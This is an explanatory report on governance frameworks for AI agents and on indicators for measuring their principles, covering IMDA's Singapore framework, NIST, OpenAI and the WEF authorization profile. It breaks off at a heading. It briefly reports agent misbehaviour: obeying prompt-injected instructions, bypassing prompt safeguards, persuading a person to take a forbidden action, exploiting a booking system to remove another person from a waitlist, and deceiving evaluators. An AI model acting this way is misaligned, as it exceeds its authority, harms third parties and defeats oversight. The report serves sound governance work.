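# Governance frameworks for AI agents and how their principles are measured

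## What AI agents, governance frameworks and governance indicators are

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. Companies and public bodies use agents to write code, answer customers, update records and make payments. A governance framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should control its agents. Most frameworks consist largely of principles. These are general aims, such as accountability or human control, that don't include a way to measure whether an organisation meets them. Governance indicators are defined quantities, each with a data source and an owner, that people use to judge whether an organisation meets a principle. Much of the argument about governing agents is about whether the available indicators measure what they are meant to measure, which researchers call construct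 validity.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces text, while an AI agent can also take actions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of the research literature, illustrates the difference with travel planning. A generative model can draft an itinerary, but an agent can also make the bookings and check that they don't clash with the traveller's other plans. A bad booking is more serious than a bad itinerary because it has already cost money by the time anyone reads it.

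There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. Researchers tend to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) places systems that only aid human decisions, or that produce outputs without acting in the world, at the low end of a scale. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, divides agency into four dimensions: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, how well the system adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without supervision. A scale is awkward for rule-writers because a product's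 label does not show whether a rule about "agents" should cover it, so they have to examine the product's components and what it can access.

An online shop might set up an agent to handle refunds. The agent's *model* is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its *instructions* are the shop's standing description of the agent's role and the refund policy. Its *memory* holds earlier messages and notes. An ordinary chatbot has these three parts too, but the agent also does *planning* and has *tools*. In planning, the model writes out steps, such as finding the order, checking the delivery date, comparing it with the policy and paying the refund. The tools here are the order database, the payment system and email. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces the next step. *Protocols* are the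 standard formats for these exchanges. IMDA names the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which connects agents to one another.

IMDA adds two parts to this list for safety, controls and logging. A control is any measure that limits, checks or records what an agent does. Logging is strictly a control too, but it is important enough for measurement to mention separately. The refund agent acts on the outside world only through tools, so a log of its tool use is a fairly direct record of its conduct. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence because, as Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023, models sometimes do not rely on it.

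### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, given its tools and its permissions on those tools. The refund agent has a small action-space if it can only look up orders. That action-space becomes large if the shop also lets it edit orders, pay refunds and email customers, even if the model and instructions stay the same. An agent that can use a whole computer with a browser has an even larger one, because it can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing.

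Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. An agent told to use its own judgement has more autonomy than one given a detailed procedure. Autonomy also depends on how closely people are involved, and IMDA distinguishes four levels of involvement, from most to least. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, a person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount, or when something fails. At the fourth, a person observes and may check the record afterwards.

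An agent's autonomy and its action-space vary separately. An agent with access to payments may have almost no autonomy, while a research agent that can only read may choose every step itself. Action-space is also easier to measure. A deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an agent to use whether or not it built it, can list the action-space from the agent's permissions before running it. Autonomy is harder to measure because it depends partly on what reviewers do while the agent runs. If a reviewer who should check each payment approves them all unread, the agent is operating at the highest level of autonomy even though its settings haven't changed.

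IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for action-space, but it helps to use "authority" only for what someone has permitted an agent to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. For example, the shop may permit the agent to refund only this month's orders but give it a login that works on every order since the shop opened. An agent can also get around a carefully written permission. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that may not take some action but may send email, so it persuades a person to take the action for it.

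### Kinds of framework

Frameworks differ in what happens to organisations that ignore them. Binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act, carries penalties. A regulator's statement of expectations usually creates no new offence, but the regulator inspects firms and can punish them under existing law, so few firms treat the statement as mere advice. Voluntary guidance has no such backing. A technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages its AI systems, sets out requirements that an outside body can check, and organisations generally choose whether to adopt it. An internal company policy binds the company's own staff, and the company can rewrite it.

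Agreements between governments do not fit neatly into this list. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) can adopt Decisions, which bind its members, and Recommendations, which are not binding but which it describes as a political commitment. The widely cited OECD AI Principles come from a Recommendation, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), so they are not binding.

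A framework's legal force doesn't indicate how precise it is. A statute can be vaguer than a company's refund policy. According to *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026), the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, the OECD principles and the main American framework all describe what organisations should govern and document but leave the implementation open. Voluntary practices can also become binding. Shavit and colleagues hoped that such practices would inform contracts, regulation and the way courts think about reasonable care.

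### From principle to audit

It takes several steps to turn a general aim into a finding that someone else can check. For the principle of human control, applied to the shop's refund agent, the steps might be as follows.

1. Principle: people should keep control of what the agent does.
2. Requirement: an employee must approve any refund above $200 before the agent pays it.
3. Control: the payment system rejects a larger refund unless it carries an approval from someone on a list.
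4. Indicator: each month the head of customer service calculates, from the payment log, the share of refunds above $200 that had a valid approval before payment.
5. Threshold: if the share falls below 100%, the shop switches off the agent's access to payments until it finds the cause.
6. Evidence: the shop keeps the payment log and the approval records, so that another person could work out the same figure.
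7. Audit: someone who neither built nor runs the agent traces a sample of refunds back to their approvals and reports whether the requirement held.

The principle does not require the figure of $200, or approval in advance rather than a review at the end of each day. Deployers choose both, and two who sincerely hold the same principle can choose differently and produce scores that can't be compared. Even if every step from principle to score is sound, the score can fail to measure what the principle is about. If an employee approves each refund without looking at it, the score is 100%, and a careful auditor would confirm it.

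Indicators come in three kinds, which fail in different ways. An indicator of structure records whether an arrangement exists, such as whether an agent has a named owner. It is easy to collect and available before the agent starts work, but a named owner may do nothing. An indicator of process records whether people and systems did what the arrangement calls for, as the approval figure does. An indicator of outcome records what happened in the world, such as whether the agent paid the wrong person and how much the shop lost.

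Most people care about outcomes, but rare harms can take a long time to appear in them. Suppose an agent makes 500 payments a month and one payment in 10,000 goes badly wrong. The chance of a year without a bad payment is 0.9999 to the power of 6,000, or about 55%, and that year would look the same as a clean year from an agent ten times safer. Deployers fall back on measures of structure and process partly for this reason and partly for convenience.

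### How measurement entered AI governance

The OECD's council adopted its Recommendation, the first AI standard agreed between governments, in May 2019. The five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability, which now includes a duty to keep decisions traceable. A 2024 revision made explicit that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm. The OECD also asked governments to develop internationally comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment. These indicators compare countries, so they would not help the shop find out whether anybody controls its refund agent. The Recommendation also focuses more on outputs than on actions. People adversely affected by a system should be able to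 challenge its output, which works well for a refused loan but less well for a deleted record, because the challenge comes after the deletion.

In *From Principles to Practice* (2020), the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposed a four-level model to close the gap for individual systems. Values state general ethical concerns, such as accountability. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value. Indicators are questions used to monitor whether the system meets a criterion, and observables are the graded answers. One question for accountability is whether the operator has clarified responsibilities with the system's manufacturer. Its observables range from a clearly defined contract, through agreements documented in another form and oral agreements, to "no".

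The AI Ethics Impact Group insisted that nobody can deduce a lower level from a higher one. For example, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both want good water, and phosphate is an indicator for both, but low phosphate suits the drinkers better than it suits the fish. How to judge the same phosphate reading therefore depends on which criterion people have chosen, so the group wanted them to debate such choices openly at every level.

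In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) found the model practicable but criticised the 2020 report for never stating any principles, despite its title. They added a level of principles between values and criteria because, in their view, a value describes what is good while a principle directs someone to act. After trying the revised model on a robot that surveys radiological hazards and on a face-swapping program, they argued that users would have to adapt the indicators to each context.

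The 2020 model has two weaknesses when applied to agents. First, the fourteen questions in its worked table for accountability are all indicators of structure and process, on matters such as contracts, insurance, an ombudsperson and logging, and none covers whether the system has harmed anyone. Second, the group wanted to summarize a system's ratings in a label like the one for energy efficiency, regardless of where the system was used. An agent's properties, unlike a refrigerator's, change whenever its deployer connects another tool. The group also set no thresholds, leaving regulators and users to decide what was acceptable.

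Singapore built software for the same purpose. In *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), its Personal Data Protection Commission described combining statistical tests with process checks to turn ethical principles into tangible results. The toolkit that followed, AI Verify, launched in May 2022, according to the International Telecommunication Union's *U4SSC Case study Singapore*. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* links principles to outcomes, outcomes to processes and processes to evidence, covering much of the chain from principle to audit.

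The National Law Review's *Singapore Open Sources World's First AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* lists eleven principles, including human agency and oversight, but the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. For human oversight, the toolkit had process checks, which deployers answered and documented themselves. The toolkit at that stage handled supervised-learning models, which learn from labelled examples, for instance to sort cases into categories. A tester can hold back some labelled cases and count the model's errors on them. This method doesn't cover an agent that may reach its goal by several routes, one of which breaks a rule. Singapore has since added a version for generative AI, and the Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*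 describes a draft kit for testing applications built on language models.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes measurement part of how an organisation manages AI risk. The framework is voluntary and has four functions. Governing means setting policies, roles and accountability, and mapping means establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect. Measuring means assessing and tracking the risks identified through mapping, and managing means acting on the results. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that breaks these functions down, includes two recommendations that would have been useful in many later texts: organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and they should evaluate whether their own metrics work.

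NIST found no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. It warned that people can game or oversimplify measures, and that laboratory results may differ from results in use. It declined to prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so the framework sets no thresholds. It also asks organisations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of deployment, which is the request that is hardest to meet for agents. Someone can describe those conditions for a model that reads X-rays in one hospital, but hardly anyone could for an agent with a web browser. NIST is now revising the framework.

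OpenAI's 2023 white paper was written specifically for AI systems that act. In it, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: checking that an agent suits its task; limiting the actions it can take and requiring approval for some of them; setting cautious default behaviour; making its activity legible; monitoring it automatically; making its actions traceable to a person; and keeping the ability to switch it off. They also explained that a low error rate can mislead, because an agent often has to complete a long sequence of correct actions and rare errors compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a task of fifty independent steps only about 60% of the time. Testing each step separately helps, but does not show whether the agent will combine the steps reliably.

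AI agents also make accountability harder to assign. In one hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have declined to delegate purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. An indicator that covers only one of these four parties will miss most of the ways the mistake could have been prevented.

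The paper contains very little that anyone could calculate. The closest it comes to a governance indicator with a threshold is a suggestion based on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. An operator might similarly shut agents down automatically when some sign of risk, such as a flood of new jobs from unknown accounts, passes a set level. Shavit and colleagues also recommended human approval for high-stakes actions, but they doubted how well it would work because a user who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly. They left open how to stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp" and how to evaluate whether human oversight is effective.

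## Singapore's voluntary framework and the case for flexible guidance

One view is that a public authority should set out the risks of AI agents and the good practices for using them, and each organisation should adapt these to its own use. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from Singapore's IMDA, is the fullest expression of this view. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced version 1.0 in Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir found no other formal framework dedicated to agentic AI. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Teo's ministry, MDDI, described its approach as putting guardrails in place while leaving space for innovation.

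The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence, and they don't have to report how far they follow it. IMDA groups its recommendations into four dimensions: assessing and bounding risks before deployment, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls and processes, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

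### Assessing and bounding the risks

IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely something is to go wrong and how bad it would be, and lists factors for each. These factors raise the impact:

- The domain tolerates little error, or important business processes depend on the agent.
- The agent can reach sensitive data, especially if its memory keeps the data between sessions.
- It can reach outside systems, where it might leak data or overload a service with requests.
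- It can change things as well as read them, or has a wide range of actions.
- Its actions are hard to undo. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting but can't take back an email to a customer.

Other factors raise the likelihood:

- The agent decides its own steps and does not follow a set procedure.
- The task has many steps or needs careful judgement.
- Outside systems expose the agent to attack, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads.
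- An outside supplier provides or runs the agent, so the deployer sees and controls less of it.
- The whole system is complex, for example because several agents hand work to one another.

Access to outside systems is on both lists because an agent can damage those systems or pick up hostile instructions from them. For example, if an online shop's refund agent reads customers' emails, anyone who emails the shop can send it hostile instructions.

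IMDA illustrates every factor but gives no scale or weights, so two deployers could apply the list correctly to the same refund agent and reach different conclusions. It also recommends threat modelling (working out how an attacker might proceed) and taint tracing (mapping how untrusted data could move through the system). Some tasks will turn out to suit an ordinary fixed program better than an agent. For the rest, the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

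The next step is to limit three things. An agent should have only the tools and data its task needs. It should have less autonomy where a standard procedure exists. Its area of impact should also be small, which might mean running it in a closed environment and having a way to take it offline.

IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt. The model reads an instruction alongside other text, which may include an attacker's, so the instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but the agent can still take it. An access control works outside the model, in software that refuses the request whatever the model writes. For example, a shop could tell its agent never to refund more than $200, or it could have the payment system reject larger refunds. Only the payment system's limit still works if the agent misreads the rule or a customer persuades it to make an exception.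 IMDA adds that different users write different instructions, while a system-level control applies to every user. Its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with permissive default settings, warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards in its prompt.

The preference has limits, because an access control can enforce only rules that someone can write down in advance. The shop can cap refunds but can't write a simple filter for genuine complaints. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards may work best for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content. It recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

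Agents also need identities, much as employees need logins, so that logs can show who did what. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and using a central system to issue and track every identity and its permissions. The record should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. Permissions should cover only the task, expire after a set time or when the session ends, and generally not pass to another agent. As a rule of thumb, employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

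IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems handle agents badly. Most assume a single person with fixed permissions, but an agent may act for several people with different permissions, or create further agents to do part of the work. IMDA also lets deployers tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent instead of a person or department. In that case, someone has to follow the chain upwards to find an accountable human.

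### Who is responsible, and when a person must approve

IMDA suggests that organisations divide duties among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users follow the policies and report faults. PwC Singapore built a system of three agents to draft sections of internal reports. It gives the use case an owner who remains accountable for responsible use, even though another team develops the system and subject specialists approve the drafts.

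IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers be clear about security, performance and data protection. If a supplier doesn't offer features such as logs of tool use or credentials with limited access, the deployer should find another solution or narrow what the agent does. The deployer remains accountable whatever the contract says. This partly settles who is accountable for a mistake like the plane ticket to Japan, but who pays for it depends on contracts and the law, not on guidance.

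IMDA also asks deployers to choose when an agent must stop and wait for a person. It suggests stopping before high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare, and irreversible ones, such as payments, permanent deletions and sending messages. It also suggests stopping for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This threshold is one of the few figures in the recommendations, and it is only an illustration. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as approval for any purchase above an amount they choose.

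The framework gives deployers more discretion than the ministry does. In a written answer to Parliament on 6 May, MDDI (2026) stated that organisations should not let an agent take a high-stakes or irreversible action unless a person has reviewed it. IMDA counts sending messages as irreversible, so a literal reading would stop a customer service agent from emailing anyone without approval.

IMDA also recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, because few people can make sense of a long log. A reviewer may need to edit a complicated plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and the deployer can require written reasons for approving or rejecting high-risk actions. The system should refuse an action if no reviewer is available or if it is a new kind of action that no policy covers. Deployers should train reviewers, make sure they know the subject, and check that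 their oversight still works, for instance by tracking override rates and response times.

### Controls, rollout and what users need to know

IMDA organizes its technical controls by the parts of an agent. It suggests making tools accept only strictly formatted input, connecting agents only to approved servers, and having agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, so that stray instructions are less likely to pass between them. Rate limits on tool use can stop an agent stuck in a loop. Before release, deployers should test the whole workflow as well as the final output.

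Because tests can't cover every situation an agent may face, IMDA recommends a gradual rollout. A deployer can start with trained users, more secure tools, or low-risk internal systems. Agents act quickly and log every step, so the usual problem once they are running is too much data. IMDA advises giving priority to high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to records, and deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one may require pausing the agent until someone investigates. The record of any failure should also be protected from deletion.

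Version 1.5 also covers changes to a running system. A new model, a modified tool, a shift in the business, worse performance or a new legal requirement can trigger a review. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, a full one for material changes such as a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Its example of a minor change is a refinement to a prompt, which is questionable because one new sentence in an agent's instructions can give it more autonomy by replacing a fixed procedure with the agent's own judgement.

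The last dimension concerns end users. People who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, should learn at the point of interaction that it is an agent. They should also know what it can do, how it uses their data, what they must check themselves and which human to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who use agents in their work also need training on which tasks suit agents, how to instruct them and how they commonly fail. IMDA warns that if agents take over entry-level tasks, staff may lose the basic skills they would need when an agent breaks down. It therefore asks organisations to identify those core skills and ensure that staff keep practising them.

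### How organisations applied it

IMDA published case studies alongside the recommendations. They are the organisations' own accounts, and IMDA had asked for cases that demonstrate the framework, so failures were unlikely to appear. None of the five below includes an error rate, but they show how differently organisations can apply the same advice.

Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences, by its own account. It first scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores put tickets into three tiers:

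| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket with the user; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

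This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but it depends heavily on the judgement that a mistake is reversible. Dayos reasons that errors in the first tier do no lasting damage because someone can correct them. A password reset for an impostor can be corrected, but the impostor may have read confidential files before a reviewer reaches the ticket up to two weeks later. The tiers could also be hard to separate, since granting an access request (first tier) can amount to changing someone's permissions (third tier).

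MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, bases its scrutiny on the agent as a whole, whereas Dayos sets an agent's freedom task by task. MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as the scope of their actions and permissions, their data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels go through a light process, and those at the middle levels need an AI impact assessment. Higher levels require a review of how the agent fits into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD does not consider monitoring enough for the highest levels. It is building software that enforces policy while agents run, and will not enable those levels until the software is in place. By default, agents built into vendors' products can't act outside those products, because no vendor has tested every combination with other companies' systems.

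The most cautious case comes from the bank OCBC, whose private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, must document how clients acquired their wealth. An agentic system reads tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, and drafts a source-of-wealth memo. Each agent does a narrow task such as extraction, drafting or checking. No agent can start work on its own or make a decision, and designated people review the results and approve the memo. That puts the system near the bottom of Chan and colleagues' scale of agency. The main remaining risk is that a busy reviewer accepts a fluent draft that contains an error.

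Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can plan, write, test and deploy software. By default, it can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. It also needs approval to fetch material from the network or run commands on the computer. Approval for a command can be permanent, for a project or for that command. Rules to allow, ask or deny govern its use of outside tools. Users and organisations can loosen or tighten the defaults for each project, which Tencent presents as a way to prevent alert fatigue, and the agent explains complicated commands in plain language. Permanent approval reduces interruptions, but a person may review only the first use of a command. Tencent therefore uses automated monitoring that requires approval again if a later command looks suspicious, for example when someone has added an extra instruction to a familiar one. Oversight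 then depends on how well the monitoring works, and the case study includes no figures on this.

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, rolled out the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. GovTech used this period to build central logging and a route to approved tool servers. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, extends access to developers in other agencies and then to vendors and contractors. GovTech also made some controls less burdensome. Users can now run the agent in a closed environment where it may execute some commands without asking each time, and they no longer have to set up complex development containers. The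 case includes no measurable condition for moving from the first phase to the second.

### The case for flexibility

Revisable guidance can keep up with a technology that is changing quickly. IMDA issued its first major revision four months after launch, faster than most legislatures could amend a statute. The revision added coverage of newer commerce protocols and of risks that arise when several agents interact, and it suggested tracking override rates and response times. A rigid rule requiring GovTech's original containers would have locked in an arrangement that GovTech dropped within months.

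Agents are also used in too many different ways for one rule to suit them all. OCBC, a bank, has a person approve every memo, while Dayos has a person check only some of its help desk's password resets. A rule strict enough for the bank would overload the help desk with approvals, while a looser one would be reckless for the bank. Fixed rules can also make oversight worse, because reviewers who face a constant stream of requests stop reading them.

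Flexibility also suits a field in which nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. In July 2026 Teo admitted that the safety problems of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). The ministry used the same reasoning in Parliament in February, when a member asked how it would audit models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework and it replied that testing standards were still developing (MDDI, 2026).

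### The objection: who falls short?

Auditors can't tell which organisations are failing to meet a voluntary framework that sets few thresholds. One shop might require approval for refunds above $200, while a similar shop requires it only above $5,000. Both can claim to follow the framework because both have defined a checkpoint for significant actions, and an auditor has no figure to contradict either claim. An auditor also has no figure for disputing a company's judgement that its remaining risk is tolerable.

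Sylvia Lim, a Member of Parliament, asked what would turn the voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI replied in May that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would adjust the framework as necessary, but it did not say what would lead it to make the standards enforceable. Cai Yinzhou, also a Member of Parliament, asked what standard of care deployers must meet. MDDI (2026) replied in August that the framework calls for controls in proportion to an agent's risks and autonomy. On tighter requirements, it referred to an earlier answer.

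The gap matters most to people who neither deploy nor use the agent. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an Australian case in which an agent that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. The framework covers what deployers should tell users, but the person removed wasn't using the agent and would have no way to know whether its deployer had followed any guidance.

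The framework is not empty of things to count, however. IMDA names some quantities directly, such as override rates, response times and the events that set off alerts. Other recommendations describe a condition that an agent or action either meets or doesn't, which a deployer could turn into a count:

| Recommendation | What a deployer could count | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Check that human oversight works | Override rate; reviewers' response times | What rate is too low, or what time too short |
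| Set alerts for suspicious behaviour | Attempts at unauthorised access; repeated tool calls within a set period | How many calls, and over what period |
| Give every agent an identity in a central system | Share of known agents with an identity and an accountable owner | How to find agents that nobody registered |
| Keep an agent's permissions within its user's own | Agents with more access than the user who authorised them | How often to check |
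| Require approval at significant checkpoints | Share of those actions with approval beforehand | Which actions are significant |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an agent | Share of agents with a notice at the point of interaction | Whether people notice or understand it |
| Review changes according to risk | Share of model updates that had a full review | Which other changes are material |

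Several of the most important recommendations do not specify anything to count. These include allocating responsibilities clearly, making approval requests digestible, ensuring that reviewers have the right expertise, preserving employees' basic skills, and accepting only a tolerable level of risk. A deployer could count training sessions or signed contracts, but neither would show that a reviewer can recognise a bad payment. Even when a recommendation does specify something to count, IMDA almost never sets a threshold.

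The ministry replies that guidance is a step towards policy. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in July that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later decisions. It would regulate according to how people use a technology, what harm might follow and whether existing measures work. It also argued that existing laws already address many AI risks, so deployers still face legal limits in the meantime. Guidance can also influence behaviour before it binds anyone. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised clients to start aligning their internal controls with the framework immediately, and said it "requires" human oversight mechanisms, although IMDA only recommends them.

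Other events in the second half of 2026 give the reply some support. In July the Monetary Authority of Singapore and financial firms published a white paper on checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out (Xinhua, *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance*, 2026). In September Teo suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). By October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). That month IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, which Chee describes as building on the framework. GovTech is now developing an internal register of the agents that public agencies deploy and the officers responsible for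 them. Jasmin Lau, a minister in the same ministry, told Parliament in November that the government would assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

The reply is convincing about why binding rules might come later, but less so about what regulators will learn in the meantime. IMDA gathers feedback and case studies from organisations that choose to send them, and a company whose reviewers approve everything without reading it has little reason to volunteer. The government could therefore learn a lot about good practice but very little about how common bad practice is. Uncertainty about the risks is a reason to hold off on fixing thresholds, but also a reason to collect comparable figures. IMDA could define a few of the counts above and invite deployers to report them, while letting each one set its own limits.

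## Written permissions and technical limits for each agent

Another view is that a principle has little effect until someone writes it down as a permission for one agent in one job and software enforces it, as with the shop's $200 limit on refunds without approval. IMDA also prefers limits built into the system, but it lets each deployer decide how to record them. The World Economic Forum (WEF) has designed a document for recording them, and the cybersecurity agencies of five countries have argued for strict limits on security grounds. The WEF and the agencies disagree about when a deployer should loosen those limits.

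### From classifying agents to authorising them

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, written with the consultancy Capgemini and published in November 2025, sets out a process for deciding how much oversight an agent needs. A deployer classifies the agent by its role, autonomy, predictability and context, then evaluates it, assesses its risks and chooses oversight in proportion to them. For example, an agent that pays refunds needs closer oversight than one that drafts replies for staff, even if both run on the same model, because their roles differ.

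A classification helps a deployer decide how much oversight an agent needs, but it doesn't determine what the agent may do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, a playbook published in May 2026, covers this second question, based on workshops and interviews with people who deploy agents. The WEF found that organisations could increasingly describe what an agent could do, but often had no consistent way to decide what it was authorised to do in a particular workflow.

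The playbook starts with a company-wide policy, which the WEF calls agent guidelines. The policy defines the main terms and names the people who can grant authority, accept risk and approve changes. It also includes a test of whether a task needs an agent, based on whether someone can define success without specifying every step. If the steps are fixed in advance, an ordinary program will be more predictable and easier to maintain.

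The policy also sorts deployments by the boundaries they cross. At level 1, agents work inside one organisation, which controls their logins and permissions. At level 2, agents from several organisations meet on one platform, whose owner enforces shared rules. At level 3, agents interact across organisations and platforms, and no central authority can check who they are or what they may do. The shop's refund agent is at level 1 as long as it uses only the shop's own systems.

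Many agents never go through formal approval, because employees can now build them without much technical skill. The WEF accepts that some will remain private experiments, but an agent needs formal authorization once it connects to company systems, works across teams or does something with significant consequences.

### The authorization profile

The main part of the playbook is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written authorisation for one deployment. A company that uses the same agent technology in two workflows needs two profiles. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's training, test results and limitations, and agent cards, which describe an agent's tools, memory and intended behaviour. Like these cards, the profile covers what a system can do, but it also records what the organisation has authorised it to do.

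The profile has seven sections, and each has a completion test. The last column below applies them to the shop's refund agent as an illustration:

| Section | When it is complete | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The organisation has formally approved the agent's mission, its limits, the situations in which it must hand over to a person, and a named deployment owner | Handles refund requests but never changes prices; the head of customer service owns it |
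| B. Operating context | The deployment owner has accepted a record of the whole workflow, including systems, types of data, jurisdictions and deployment level | Order database, payment system and email; customers' names and addresses; level 1 |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Every permission is classed as permitted, conditional or prohibited; every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver; the agent's starting limits and the requirements for widening them are explicit | May read orders; needs approval for refunds above $200; may not delete orders |
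| D. Controls and enforcement | In design, every limit in Section C has a technical control. Before release, the controls work in the live system and nobody can bypass them in normal operation | The payment system rejects a refund above $200 without a valid approval |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | In design, the agent has a justified risk tier, which determines the evidence it needs. Before release, it has met the thresholds for that tier, and the results belong to the exact version going live | Passes a set of test requests that includes fraudulent ones |
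| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Before release, logs and alerts are live and staff have practised escalation. In use, staff can reconstruct every consequential event and record every material change | The log links each refund to the customer's request, the tools used and the approver |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | The deployment owner, the owner of the risk and any required security or compliance staff have approved the release and set review dates | Review every six months and whenever the model changes |

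The deployer completes the profile in three phases, each ending with a gate. In the first, *system design and assessment*, the deployer completes Sections A to C, designs the controls and tests for D and E, and identifies who must sign Section G. The WEF wants the deployer to specify the architecture before the final risk rating, because the same model can carry very different risks depending on its tools, memory and surrounding checkpoints. The deployment owner and the risk owner must both approve the draft before the next phase.

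During *prepare and deploy*, engineers build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox, which mirrors the working environment but prevents irreversible actions. The tests cover missing information, broken tools and deliberate attacks. Staff also rehearse pausing the agent, revoking its access and undoing its work. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that a sandbox can't fully reproduce live conditions and says testers should allow for deceptive behaviour during evaluation. The agent therefore begins live work with conservative limits and full monitoring.

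The last phase, *monitor and improve*, lasts as long as the agent is in use. The deployer repeats the tests at set intervals, investigates incidents and near misses, and checks whether each proposed change affects the agent's scope, authority, controls or evaluation. If it does, the deployer must update the profile and may need new approvals. This test is better than the one in IMDA's example, which treats any refined prompt as a minor change. When the deployer retires an agent, it must revoke the agent's access and hand its tasks to a person or another system.

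#### The register of consequential events

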